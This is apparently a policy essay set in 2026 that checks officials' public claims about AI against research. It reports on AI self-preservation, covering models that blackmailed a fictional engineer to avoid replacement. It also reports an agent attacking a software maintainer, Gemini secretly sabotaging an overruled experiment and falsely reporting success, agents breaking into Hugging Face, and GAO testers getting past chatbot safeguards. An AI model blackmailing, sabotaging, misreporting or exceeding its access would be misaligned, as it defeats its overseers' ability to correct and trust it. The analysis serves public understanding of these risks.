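The variance measures uncertainty. Suppose he expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 points and a study finds 5. If he is as uncertain as the study, k is one half and he moves to 4. If his margin of error is only a third of the study's, k is one tenth and he moves to 3.2. An observer would find it hard to tell him from someone who refuses to listen, but his mistake, if he made one, was being so sure beforehand.

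*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) compared people's answers with this standard. The 400 respondents came mainly from workshops and offices of two development banks. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Each respondent assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw two hypothetical results that were randomly better or worse than expected, and then assigned probabilities again. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, although they reported knowing less about the programmes.

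Respondents gave more weight to good news than to bad, and the three groups did not differ significantly in this. In one estimate, k was 0.17 higher for good news. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies a typical respondent would estimate an effect of 4.5 points, while a Bayesian would estimate 4.1. The respondent's expected range for the true effect would also be 31 percent too narrow. But k should normally fall between 0 and 1, and only 55 percent of respondents' values did. Among those respondents, the preference for good news was smaller and not statistically significant.

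Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news among Brazilian officials. They estimated the difference at 0.02, with a standard error of 0.07. The 0.17 estimate has a standard error of 0.06. The two estimates are on roughly the same scale and could differ this much by chance.

Both teams found that officials pay too little attention to how precise a study is. In Brazil, officials should have given a Colombian study about 11 times the relative weight of a much smaller Jamaican one, but they gave it less than twice as much. Vivalt and Coville found that people respond better to precision when they see a sample size instead of a confidence interval. An official may therefore understand the British and American test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 better if told that the model completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. Officials do take some account of uncertainty. When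 respondents divided real money between programmes, those who saw wide confidence intervals gave 8 points less to cash transfers and 6 points more to further research.

An abstract in The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change* reports that people who strongly believe in man-made warming changed their minds more after unexpectedly bad news, while others changed theirs more after unexpectedly good news. If officials react to AI in the same way, a report with both good and bad news about a new model could leave worried and unworried officials further apart.

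### What officials know about AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. Asked whether they would feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, 52 percent said no and 30 percent said yes. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflicts or the chance of a war between great powers.

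These answers measure confidence, which can mislead. The policymakers Vivalt and Coville tested were more confident than researchers about programmes they knew less well, so the 30 percent who felt informed may not have known more than their colleagues. The survey also predates AI agents that could break into other companies' systems, and most of the officials surveyed did not expect to make decisions about AI within a few years.

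Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two waves. Among Republicans it rose from 43 to 68 percent, and among Democrats from 75 to 84. The change is consistent with officials responding to a technology they could try for themselves, though Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes. The parties mostly agreed about what AI would do and disagreed much more about policy. Better information about the risks might not remove that disagreement, because officials who expect the same harms can still want different amounts of government intervention.

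Experiments on briefing officials about AI are harder to find than surveys. DellaVigna and colleagues list one that gave AI training to 301 Pakistani deputy ministers, but it measured their support for AI in policy, not their understanding of its dangers. They also list an experiment by Toma and Bell in which 192 employees of 22 American federal agencies assessed hypothetical government programmes. According to Vivalt and Coville, decision aids had some success in improving how such officials used evidence. These employees are the closest group to the White House in any of the experiments, none of which tested White House staff.

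### From tax letters to AI

A mayor who hears about reminder letters can rely on several trials that measured the same thing. An official who wants to know whether AI agents will escape human control has a few incidents to go on, including the July attack on Hugging Face, and each involved particular models in particular conditions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts designed to find out why they judge the danger so differently. Under the Bayesian model, when specialists disagree this much, an official has grounds for only a small change in his view, and no grounds for certainty that the danger is a hoax.

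The Brazilian mayors heard the findings from a nonpartisan association they trusted, while Trump hears about AI from executives whose companies have a great deal to gain or lose. He would also have to accept much larger costs than the cost of sending a letter. Each difference makes it less likely that accurate information would change his policy as easily as it changed theirs.

Test results for an AI model may also go out of date before they change politicians' minds. Two of the Danish researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, write in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that they expect evidence to change politicians' attitudes eventually, because few can stay credible if they deny unambiguous facts for long. But developers can replace a model within months, and a sceptic can then say that the old result no longer applies.

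The White House has some advantages over the Danish councillors. A president has staff who can work out the percentages for him, whereas the councillors read their tables alone. A cyberattack on a bank would also hold his attention better than a survey question, and officials responded to Mythos within days.

The finding about routines seems the most likely to carry over, because it depends more on how organisations work than on the subject of the evidence. When Mythos alarmed the White House, the Commerce Department's centre already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and within weeks it signed similar ones with three more developers. The industry-funded standards body would have been a new organisation, and Trump did not agree to it. Both cases fit the pattern DellaVigna and colleagues found in the cities, but they are weak evidence for it because three prominent executives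 also lobbied Trump against the standards body.

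## Official statements checked against the evidence

The president's briefings are not public, but anyone can compare officials' public statements with published research. Four cases suit this check because the speaker, date and words are on record, and researchers have measured at least part of what the speaker was talking about. In three, Trump or David Sacks was reassuring the public. In the fourth, a senator and people who warned the government about biological weapons expressed alarm.

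These cases cannot show how often officials are wrong. Remarks usually become well known because someone disputes them, so well-known remarks probably contain more errors than ordinary ones. The count also depends on whether claims made together are counted separately. Sacks, for example, made three claims about a single study in one interview. A politician may also exaggerate something he understands well, so a false statement does not prove that he was badly briefed.

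| Claim | Speaker and date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers revised their prompt over 200 times to get an AI model to blackmail someone | Sacks, April 2026 | Accurate in substance, though the exact number is unconfirmed |
| The model was only following a form of instruction | Sacks, April 2026 | Wrong, though the researchers steered it hard |
| Nobody has seen such behaviour outside tests | Sacks, April 2026 | Partly accurate |
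| America leads China in AI by about a year | Trump, 10 September 2026 | Partly accurate |
| ChatGPT taught itself advanced chemistry | Senator Chris Murphy, March 2023 | Wrong |
| AI may soon let many more people carry out biological attacks | Dario Amodei, July 2023 | A forecast, and so not a factual claim; evidence on novices does not support it so far |
| The danger of AI taking over is a hoax | Trump, 14 September 2026 | Wrong as an accusation; otherwise a forecast |

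### Sacks on the blackmail study

In April 2026 Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, criticised an experiment in which AI models blackmailed a fictional company's staff. He said the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get this result, according to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He added that the model was not scheming but "engaging in a form of instruction", and that a year later nobody had seen the behaviour "in the wild".

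Anthropic published the experiment in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. It grew out of a test of the company's own model, Claude Opus 4. Nolan (2025) describes the set-up in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. The researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also encouraged it to think about the long-term consequences of its actions. The model could either accept being replaced or threaten to reveal the affair.

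Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. It used an adapted version of the blackmail test for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, so their results are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
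| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (adapted test) | Meta | 12% |
| o3 (adapted test) | OpenAI | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted test) | OpenAI | 1% |

These percentages are shares of repeated runs of one scenario, which the researchers had picked because it produced blackmail. They don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

Sacks's figure of 200 probably comes from a social media post by Aengus Lynch, who led the study. A forum discussion, *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, quotes Lynch as writing that he triggered blackmail in Claude "after iterating hundreds of prompts". Sacks may have turned "hundreds" into "over 200", or he may have had another source.

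Sacks left out the rest of Lynch's sentence, in which Lynch said the same prompts also produced blackmail in every other frontier model. Lynch overstated this, since o4-mini rarely resorted to blackmail. But the prompts worked well on models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, which suggests the researchers had not merely found a quirk of Claude's.

A long search for the right prompt does not discredit the result. If a bank hires people to break into its vault and they succeed after 200 failures, the bank still learns that there is a way in. But their success can't be used to estimate how often burglars rob banks. Sacks likewise had reason to object to anyone who cited the 96 percent as an estimate of how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use.

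His view also had support from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute. Their 2025 critique, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares studies of AI scheming with the attempts to teach language to apes. The ape researchers assumed that they would know language when they saw it, and this held the field back. The critique argues that many AI studies use elaborate fictional scenarios that seem designed to encourage unethical behaviour, and then report the behaviour as evidence of scheming. It also objects when people turn such results into the claim that models "are attempting to avoid shut down", which others then cite as evidence that AI might destroy humanity.

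### Whether the model was following instructions

Sacks said that the scenario made blackmail "really the only logical result". Anthropic's researchers conceded much of this, writing that they had forced the models to choose between failing and causing harm, and that models usually have other options in real work. In a harsher test, which the researchers called "extremely contrived", most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

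The threat of replacement gave the models a reason to act, but no one instructed them to blackmail anybody. They could have accepted replacement, and DeepSeek-R1 did something other than blackmail in about a fifth of its runs. Lynch reported that either of two conditions was enough to cause harmful behaviour: a conflict between the agent's goals and the developers', or a threat to replace the agent or reduce its autonomy.

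A better version of Sacks's argument is that the model was playing a part. Anthropic's own staff came to a similar conclusion in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026), which traces the behaviour largely to gaps in safety training. Claude 4's training had consisted mostly of conversations, with hardly any examples of an agent using tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction might. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

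One result from 2025 fits this explanation less well. In a version of the blackmail test that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in less than 7 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If the model were playing a part, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was being tested. However, its written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so the comparison is not conclusive.

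It makes little difference to someone who has given an agent access to a company's email whether a threat comes from a wish to survive or from imitating a film, but the explanation matters a great deal for fixing the problem. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which lowered its misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people facing their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

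The Next Web (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. This is encouraging, but a model trained on scenarios resembling the test can score zero and still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than later models did.

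Sacks and Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board for Google Cloud, both misdescribed the study. Atkins drew attention to it by saying that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", but in the blackmail test, the researchers had given the model access to the emails.

### Whether anything similar has happened outside tests

When Sacks spoke, there was no well-documented case of an AI agent blackmailing someone on its own initiative. That was partly because Anthropic had spent months training the behaviour out of its models. The study he called irresponsible had helped to start that effort.

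However, a case in February 2026, two months before the interview, came close to blackmail. An autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun published an article personally attacking a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, after he rejected the agent's contribution. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, interpret this as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind, and call it a real-world warning sign. It was not blackmail, because the agent published the article at once instead of threatening to. Owners can also shape such an agent's personality and goals, so it is hard to know how much of the idea was the agent's own. Sacks's statement was correct about blackmail in the strict sense, but too broad about agents putting pressure on people who obstruct them.

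The incidents of the following summer were more serious but less like blackmail. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without threatening to expose anyone's secrets. The attack began inside a test but reached a real company. It does not refute what Sacks said about blackmail, but it undermines the reassuring conclusion a listener might have drawn, that AI models misbehave only when researchers script the behavior.

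New simulations also suggest that models don't simply obey. Lynch and colleagues told each model that it was working on a research project inside an AI company. In the clearest case, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its inner states, and the fictional team overruled it. Gemini then secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so that the procedure did nothing, and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted this only when the project leader questioned it directly.

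Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20, and ten other models never did in 200 runs combined. Several of those ten interfered without permission but told the team. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models on these figures because they developed the scenario by trying it out on some of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

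Sacks's description fits another of their simulations much better, one in which GPT-5.5 helped conceal fraud by following instructions. A fictional company founder asked the model to tidy up a spreadsheet that showed a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. It removed the entry, as he had asked, and refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.

### Trump on the lead over China

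On 10 September 2026, Trump told reporters in Dallas that America was leading China in AI. "I would say a year, which is, you know, considered a lot," he said, according to Business Standard. He gave no source and didn't say what he was measuring.

Several organisations had published estimates in the months before. Two of the figures for GLM-5.2 below are calculated from the release dates of the Z.ai and American models that the Commerce Department's centre judged to be similar.

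| Source | Date (2026) | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Open models with closed ones | 4 months |
| DeepSeek | Spring | Its V4 Pro with the best American models, on its own choice of tests | 2 months |
| CAISI | May | The same model, on the centre's tests | 8 months |
| David Sacks | June | China with America, without a published method | 6 to 9 months |
| UK AISI | July | Performance on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
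| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 with American models, hacking | 4 months |

All of these lags are shorter than a year. The longest is nine months, the upper figure given by Sacks, who was Trump's adviser. But the figures measure different things, and none measures exactly what Trump was talking about.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared open models with closed ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese and most of the strongest closed ones are American, so people use the gap between open and closed models to estimate the gap between the countries. But American companies publish open models too, and a Chinese company may keep its best model private. The comparison would also change immediately if a leading American laboratory released its best model openly, even though China would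 have built nothing new.

The UK institute looked only at cyber tasks. GLM-5.2's uneven results show that a country can be close behind in one skill and far behind in another. The hacking figure is most relevant to officials worried about Chinese hackers, but those worried about the economy need a broader measure.

The choice of tests matters too, and helps to explain why DeepSeek and the Commerce Department's centre differed by six months about one model.

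How long ago America had a model as good as China's best can also differ from how long China will need to match America's best. Suppose an American model reaches a certain score in January. In June, a Chinese model first matches that score, while another American model reaches a much higher one. Looking back from June, the lag is five months. If Chinese developers then need until the following March to match the higher score, America's lead in June was really nine months. Most published estimates are backward-looking because nobody has data on the future. They understate the lead if China's progress is slowing relative to America's and overstate it if China's progress is speeding up.

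All the measurements also depend on models that testers can access. American companies have stronger models than they have released, and Chinese companies may too. Trump could have based his figure on unreleased models described in a private briefing. He could equally have meant advanced chips or data centres, where a lead in months means something different.

Trump's statement was therefore partly accurate. He was right that America was ahead, but a year was longer than any of the published estimates of the lead, though his "I would say" showed that he was estimating. The published estimates all predate his remark, and a single strong release by either side could make them out of date.

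Oddly, the exaggeration weakens Trump's own case against slowing down. A review that delayed American developers by 30 days would use up a twelfth of a one-year lead but a quarter of a four-month one. Someone who believes in the longer lead can afford more caution. (The testing that the administration asks for delays only a model's release, and developers can go on training the next one in the meantime, so the real cost would be smaller in either case.)

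### Alarm that went beyond the evidence

In March 2023, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had taught itself to do advanced chemistry. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told him, "Every sentence is incorrect," and called his description dangerously misinformed, VentureBeat reported.

Murphy was wrong about how such a system works, and nothing learned about ChatGPT since then has made his description correct. Developers train a language model to predict text, and that text includes a great deal of chemistry written by people. The model doesn't choose which subjects to learn. Murphy was partly right, because nobody had programmed chemical rules into ChatGPT and some of its abilities did surprise its makers. But "taught itself" suggests that the model has a will of its own, which is what made the statement alarming.

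Murphy may have picked up the idea from a briefing or a talk. That same month, Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against harmful technology, told an audience in San Francisco that AI models had silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry. If this claim reached Murphy, he accurately repeated something that sounded expert, and the error originated with his sources.

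Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House on AI, told VentureBeat that Murphy was genuinely concerned and was not trying to mislead anyone, but that he suspected "a concerted campaign" to bring only this message to people at the highest levels of power. He said he did not know who was behind it. He worried that talk of sentient machines would distract officials from harm that computers were already doing, such as automated decisions that led to audits of Black taxpayers at three times the rate of white ones. Sacks, from the opposite political side, later also alleged an organised scare. Neither man offered much proof of coordination.

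The warnings about biological weapons were more careful. In July 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that AI tools could already fill in some of the steps needed to make such a weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that they would fill in the rest within two to three years, allowing many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. He based this on a study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts, but the company kept most of it private because the details were dangerous, so senators could not check the findings themselves.

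The first public experiments gave little support to fears about the models of that time. RAND's trial found no significant benefit from using a language model, but it tested only planning on paper. Making a virus also takes manual skill, and it was unclear whether people could learn that from a chatbot.

Hong and colleagues tested this directly in a study published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

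These percentages amount to 4 out of 77 people and 5 out of 76, so the comparison is very imprecise. A rough calculation puts AI's effect on the completion rate anywhere from a drop of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6, which would nearly double it. The models may still have helped. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The trial is fairly convincing evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists.

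Developers had been more cautious about models of about that generation. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training. In July OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm. The trial does not show that these precautions were mistaken, because neither company had claimed proof of the danger, and a precaution against something so destructive can be worth taking even if the harm is unlikely.

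Amodei's forecast ran until the summer of 2026, but the trial covered only the beginning of that period and tested none of the much stronger models of 2026. It also tested only beginners, whereas he had warned about "many more" people, who might include biology graduates with some laboratory experience. Such graduates have less to learn from a chatbot about handling cells, but may gain more from help with planning and troubleshooting failed experiments. Officials who were told in 2023 that AI would soon let anybody make a biological weapon heard an exaggeration, and it is also an exaggeration to tell them now that a trial has disproved the danger.

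### Trump on the "hoax"

In a post on 14 September 2026, Trump dismissed an AI takeover and "all other things bad" as a hoax. In a call to the All-In Summit later that day, he said "the whole thing" was a hoax, according to ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*.

Calling the warnings a hoax accuses the people who give them of saying what they don't believe. That accusation can be checked, at least in part. Jacob Coxon, who gave up his job at Anthropic over the issue, wrote when he left that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, Business Standard reported. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him while still working at the company.

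Better evidence comes from people who had less to gain or lose. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. But the respondents were mostly academics and engineers, and they answered three years before the September dispute, so while they may be mistaken, it is very hard to believe that they were all taking part in a deception.

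Some companies may still exaggerate. ITPro mentions the suspicion that the alarm is meant to raise interest in Anthropic before it goes public, or to hold back competitors. An executive can have such motives and still believe what he says.

"All other things bad" is the easiest part to refute, because some bad things had already happened. OpenAI had admitted two months earlier that its agents broke into Hugging Face. ABC News reported that Trump himself credited his administration with stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In June his Commerce Department had cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. That decision makes sense only if the government believed the models could do damage in the wrong hands.

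The House speaker, Mike Johnson, offered a narrower reading of Trump's position the next day. He told reporters that Trump was only denying that everyone would "be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Trump has a good chance of being right about that, but Hubinger didn't predict otherwise, since someone who puts the risk of extinction at a little over 10 percent expects that humanity will probably survive. A person can agree with Johnson that we will probably all be alive in ten years and still find a one-in-ten chance of extinction intolerable.

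Trump also promised that robots would not march into American cities. Amodei warned about a swarm of agents taking over the internet, and Coxon about systems that could "hack anything", neither of which would require robots.

Experts disagree widely about how likely such disasters are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. After months of debate, the typical AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. In October 2024, Yann LeCun, a winner of computer science's Turing Award, dismissed such fears as "complete B.S." Two months later Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that award with LeCun and won a Nobel Prize for helping invent the methods behind today's AI, said he saw a 10 to 20 percent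 chance of extinction within 30 years.

| Who | When | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues (median) | 2023 | Extinction, or a permanent loss of power over our future | 100 years | 5% |
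| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | 10 to 20% |
| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |

The figures are not strictly comparable because they cover different events and periods, but allowing for this makes the disagreement larger. Hubinger gives a higher probability for one decade than the superforecasters gave for most of a century. The older estimates were also made before AI agents could attack other companies, and some of the forecasters would surely answer differently today.

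Even one group's answers are inconsistent. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely AI was to lead to extinction or a similar disaster for any reason, and the median answer was 5 percent. They asked others how likely the same disaster was to happen because humans could not control AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because the first includes it. An official should therefore treat any single number as a sign of how worried a person is, rather than as a measurement like the score on a hacking test.

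Jensen Huang went further on stage that day, saying that predictions of this kind are "not grounded in science", according to Business Standard's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*. He has a point, since no experiment can establish the chance of an event that has never happened. But the same objection applies to Trump's assurance, in the call that Huang had just put on speaker, that robots taking over the world is "not going to happen". Trump also expressed more certainty in his forecast than Hubinger did in his.

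## Other ways to organise technical advice

An official who doubts a company's or the president's claim about AI needs advisers who have tested the models and can report the results without the White House's permission. Britain, the European Union and Congress each have bodies that do part of this work. These bodies differ in their funding, whether they can demand information, and how much they publish.

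### Britain's testing institute

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. It does much the same work as the US Commerce Department's testing centre and has more than 100 technical staff. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million. Egan and colleagues give $88 million for the 2026 fiscal year, nearly nine times the American centre's $10 million.

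The funding gap is about to widen. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million (roughly $160 million) for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At its present rate, the American centre would take about 16 years to receive that much.

The institute has no legal right to see a model. Companies give it access voluntarily, as they do the American centre, so its larger budget improves its tests but not its access. It publishes more than the American centre, and developers' own reports list weaknesses it found, so a member of Congress can learn about flaws in American models from British work.

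Britain is also setting up a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents (Professional Security's *Budget comments*). After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI chose the outside investigators and the dates they examined. A government unit could decide for itself which dates to examine, but without legal powers it would still have to ask the company for its logs.

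Well-funded testers can still be influenced by companies or by the government's commercial aims. The industry association techUK had lobbied for more money for the institute and called the increase "a welcome win" in its *Budget Bytes*. Companies may want a competent tester, or one that is grateful to them. A separate British programme on biological threats will cost the government £165 million and receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits cost the companies much less than their face value, but officials who depend on them may hesitate to criticise the donors. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government also gives a commercial reason for the security spending, which is to give investors confidence to build in Britain.

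### A report that records disagreement

For the International AI Safety Report, about 100 experts review the published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what might go wrong and how well the safeguards work. The report includes no tests of its own. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain provides the secretariat. More than 30 countries, along with the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, have named people to an advisory panel.

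Under Bengio's arrangement, the panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. Bengio's approach prevents a government from deleting a sentence it dislikes, but it also lets every government say it never agreed to the text.

Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the competing positions instead of averaging them. The January 2025 edition said that some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it a risk of modest likelihood that deserves attention because it would be so severe. A president who read that would learn that informed people hold all three views, but would need a survey like the one by Katja Grace and colleagues to learn how many hold each.

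The report also publishes a full edition only about once a year, and developers can release several models in that time. It added two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 for this reason. A yearly review can correct an official's general understanding of the risks, but it would not have helped anyone decide what to do about Mythos in April.

### Powers to demand answers in the EU

The EU can insist on information. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and it has several powers:

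- It can require a developer to hand over documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- If that isn't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access for this purpose, including to source code.
- It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.
- It can fine a developer that refuses or gives misleading answers up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

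The strictest duties, which include reporting serious incidents, apply to models that might cause harm on a large scale. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

A scientific panel advises the EU's AI Office. The European Commission selects its members, who must be independent of AI developers. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the office a "qualified alert", which can lead to an evaluation. The panel cannot order anything itself, so the office may still disregard it. American scientists have no comparable formal way to prompt a federal test.

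Egan and colleagues put the AI Office's starting budget at $54.2 million and its staff at more than 100 experts. Its enforcement powers are four months old, too new to judge by their results. It is also unclear how far those powers cover a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was using one of the models behind the July attack.

When an office that can impose a fine, such as the EU's, questions a company, the company's lawyers are likely to write the answer and will disclose little beyond what the law requires. Engineers can speak more freely to British testers, who cannot punish them, but only for as long as the company finds this useful. The EU's arrangement is therefore better for obtaining facts that a company would prefer to hide, while the British one is better for problems that the company's engineers have not yet understood and would like help with.

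### How Congress informs itself

Congress has plenty of people offering to explain AI. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI a combined $6 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Lawmakers' offices that lack technical staff get briefings sponsored by the companies instead. The New Republic's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad* argues that Congress is "drowning in advice" and lacks the capacity to work out which of it is true.

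The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has some of that capacity. Members can ask it to look into a subject, as they did in March with terrorists' use of AI, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). In 2019 the GAO set up an office for science and technology assessment and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. The office also writes short introductions for lawmakers, including one on the malicious use of generative AI.

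In the spring of 2026 the GAO secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. Investigators tried to plan a bomb attack with two of the platforms and an attack on the electrical grid with the other two, assigned at random. All four refused some requests, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got around these safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Experts they consulted judged the plans largely viable.

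FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the companies did not know about the tests. They therefore could not prepare for them or choose which version the testers saw. The Commerce Department's centre cannot test an unreleased model without the company's knowledge.

But the GAO ran only one test on each platform. Even if the four platforms were identical, four successes out of four would be consistent with a true success rate of about 40 percent. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms. Its investigators also wrote the plans themselves, using outside sources and their own experience, and nobody attempted the same task without AI. The tests show that the safeguards can fail, but not how much the models helped. Hassan went beyond this evidence when she said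 that a terrorist could "walk away with a concrete playbook". The findings came out on 18 November, about six months after the tests, and the companies had changed their models by then.

The Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions and summarises bills, has trouble keeping up with its existing work. Its director told a House committee that it had tried to use AI to clear a backlog of summaries, testing six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, but less than 3 percent of the results met its standards (FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*). She asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five specialists.

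### The office that Congress closed

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to explain technology to lawmakers. Its supporters had complained that Congress depended on the executive branch for technical advice. In the debate over the OTA, Representative Chuck Mosher said Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies' experts. The OTA produced about 750 assessments and other papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

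The OTA's 1980 work on explosives shows how it handled a dispute between interested parties. Congress was considering whether to make manufacturers add chemical markers to explosives so that police could trace a bomb. Manufacturers said the markers were costly and would not work, and law enforcement agencies had their own views. The OTA found that markers could help the police but raised real concerns about safety and cost. It set out the options without choosing one. Congress sided with the manufacturers, but it could check their claims against the OTA's findings.

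Congress could also use the OTA's work to check the White House. In 1983, the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to find leakers. The OTA concluded that polygraphs detected stress but could not reliably show whether lying had caused it, and Congress temporarily halted the expansion.

Congress stopped the OTA's funding in 1995 as part of a drive to shrink the government. Critics called its reports slow, expensive and sometimes biased, and said that other bodies did the same work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* recounts that Senate Republicans thought the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties. The service's backlog of bill summaries weakens that argument today. The complaint about speed still applies, because a report that takes a year or more would be out of date for most questions about frontier AI.

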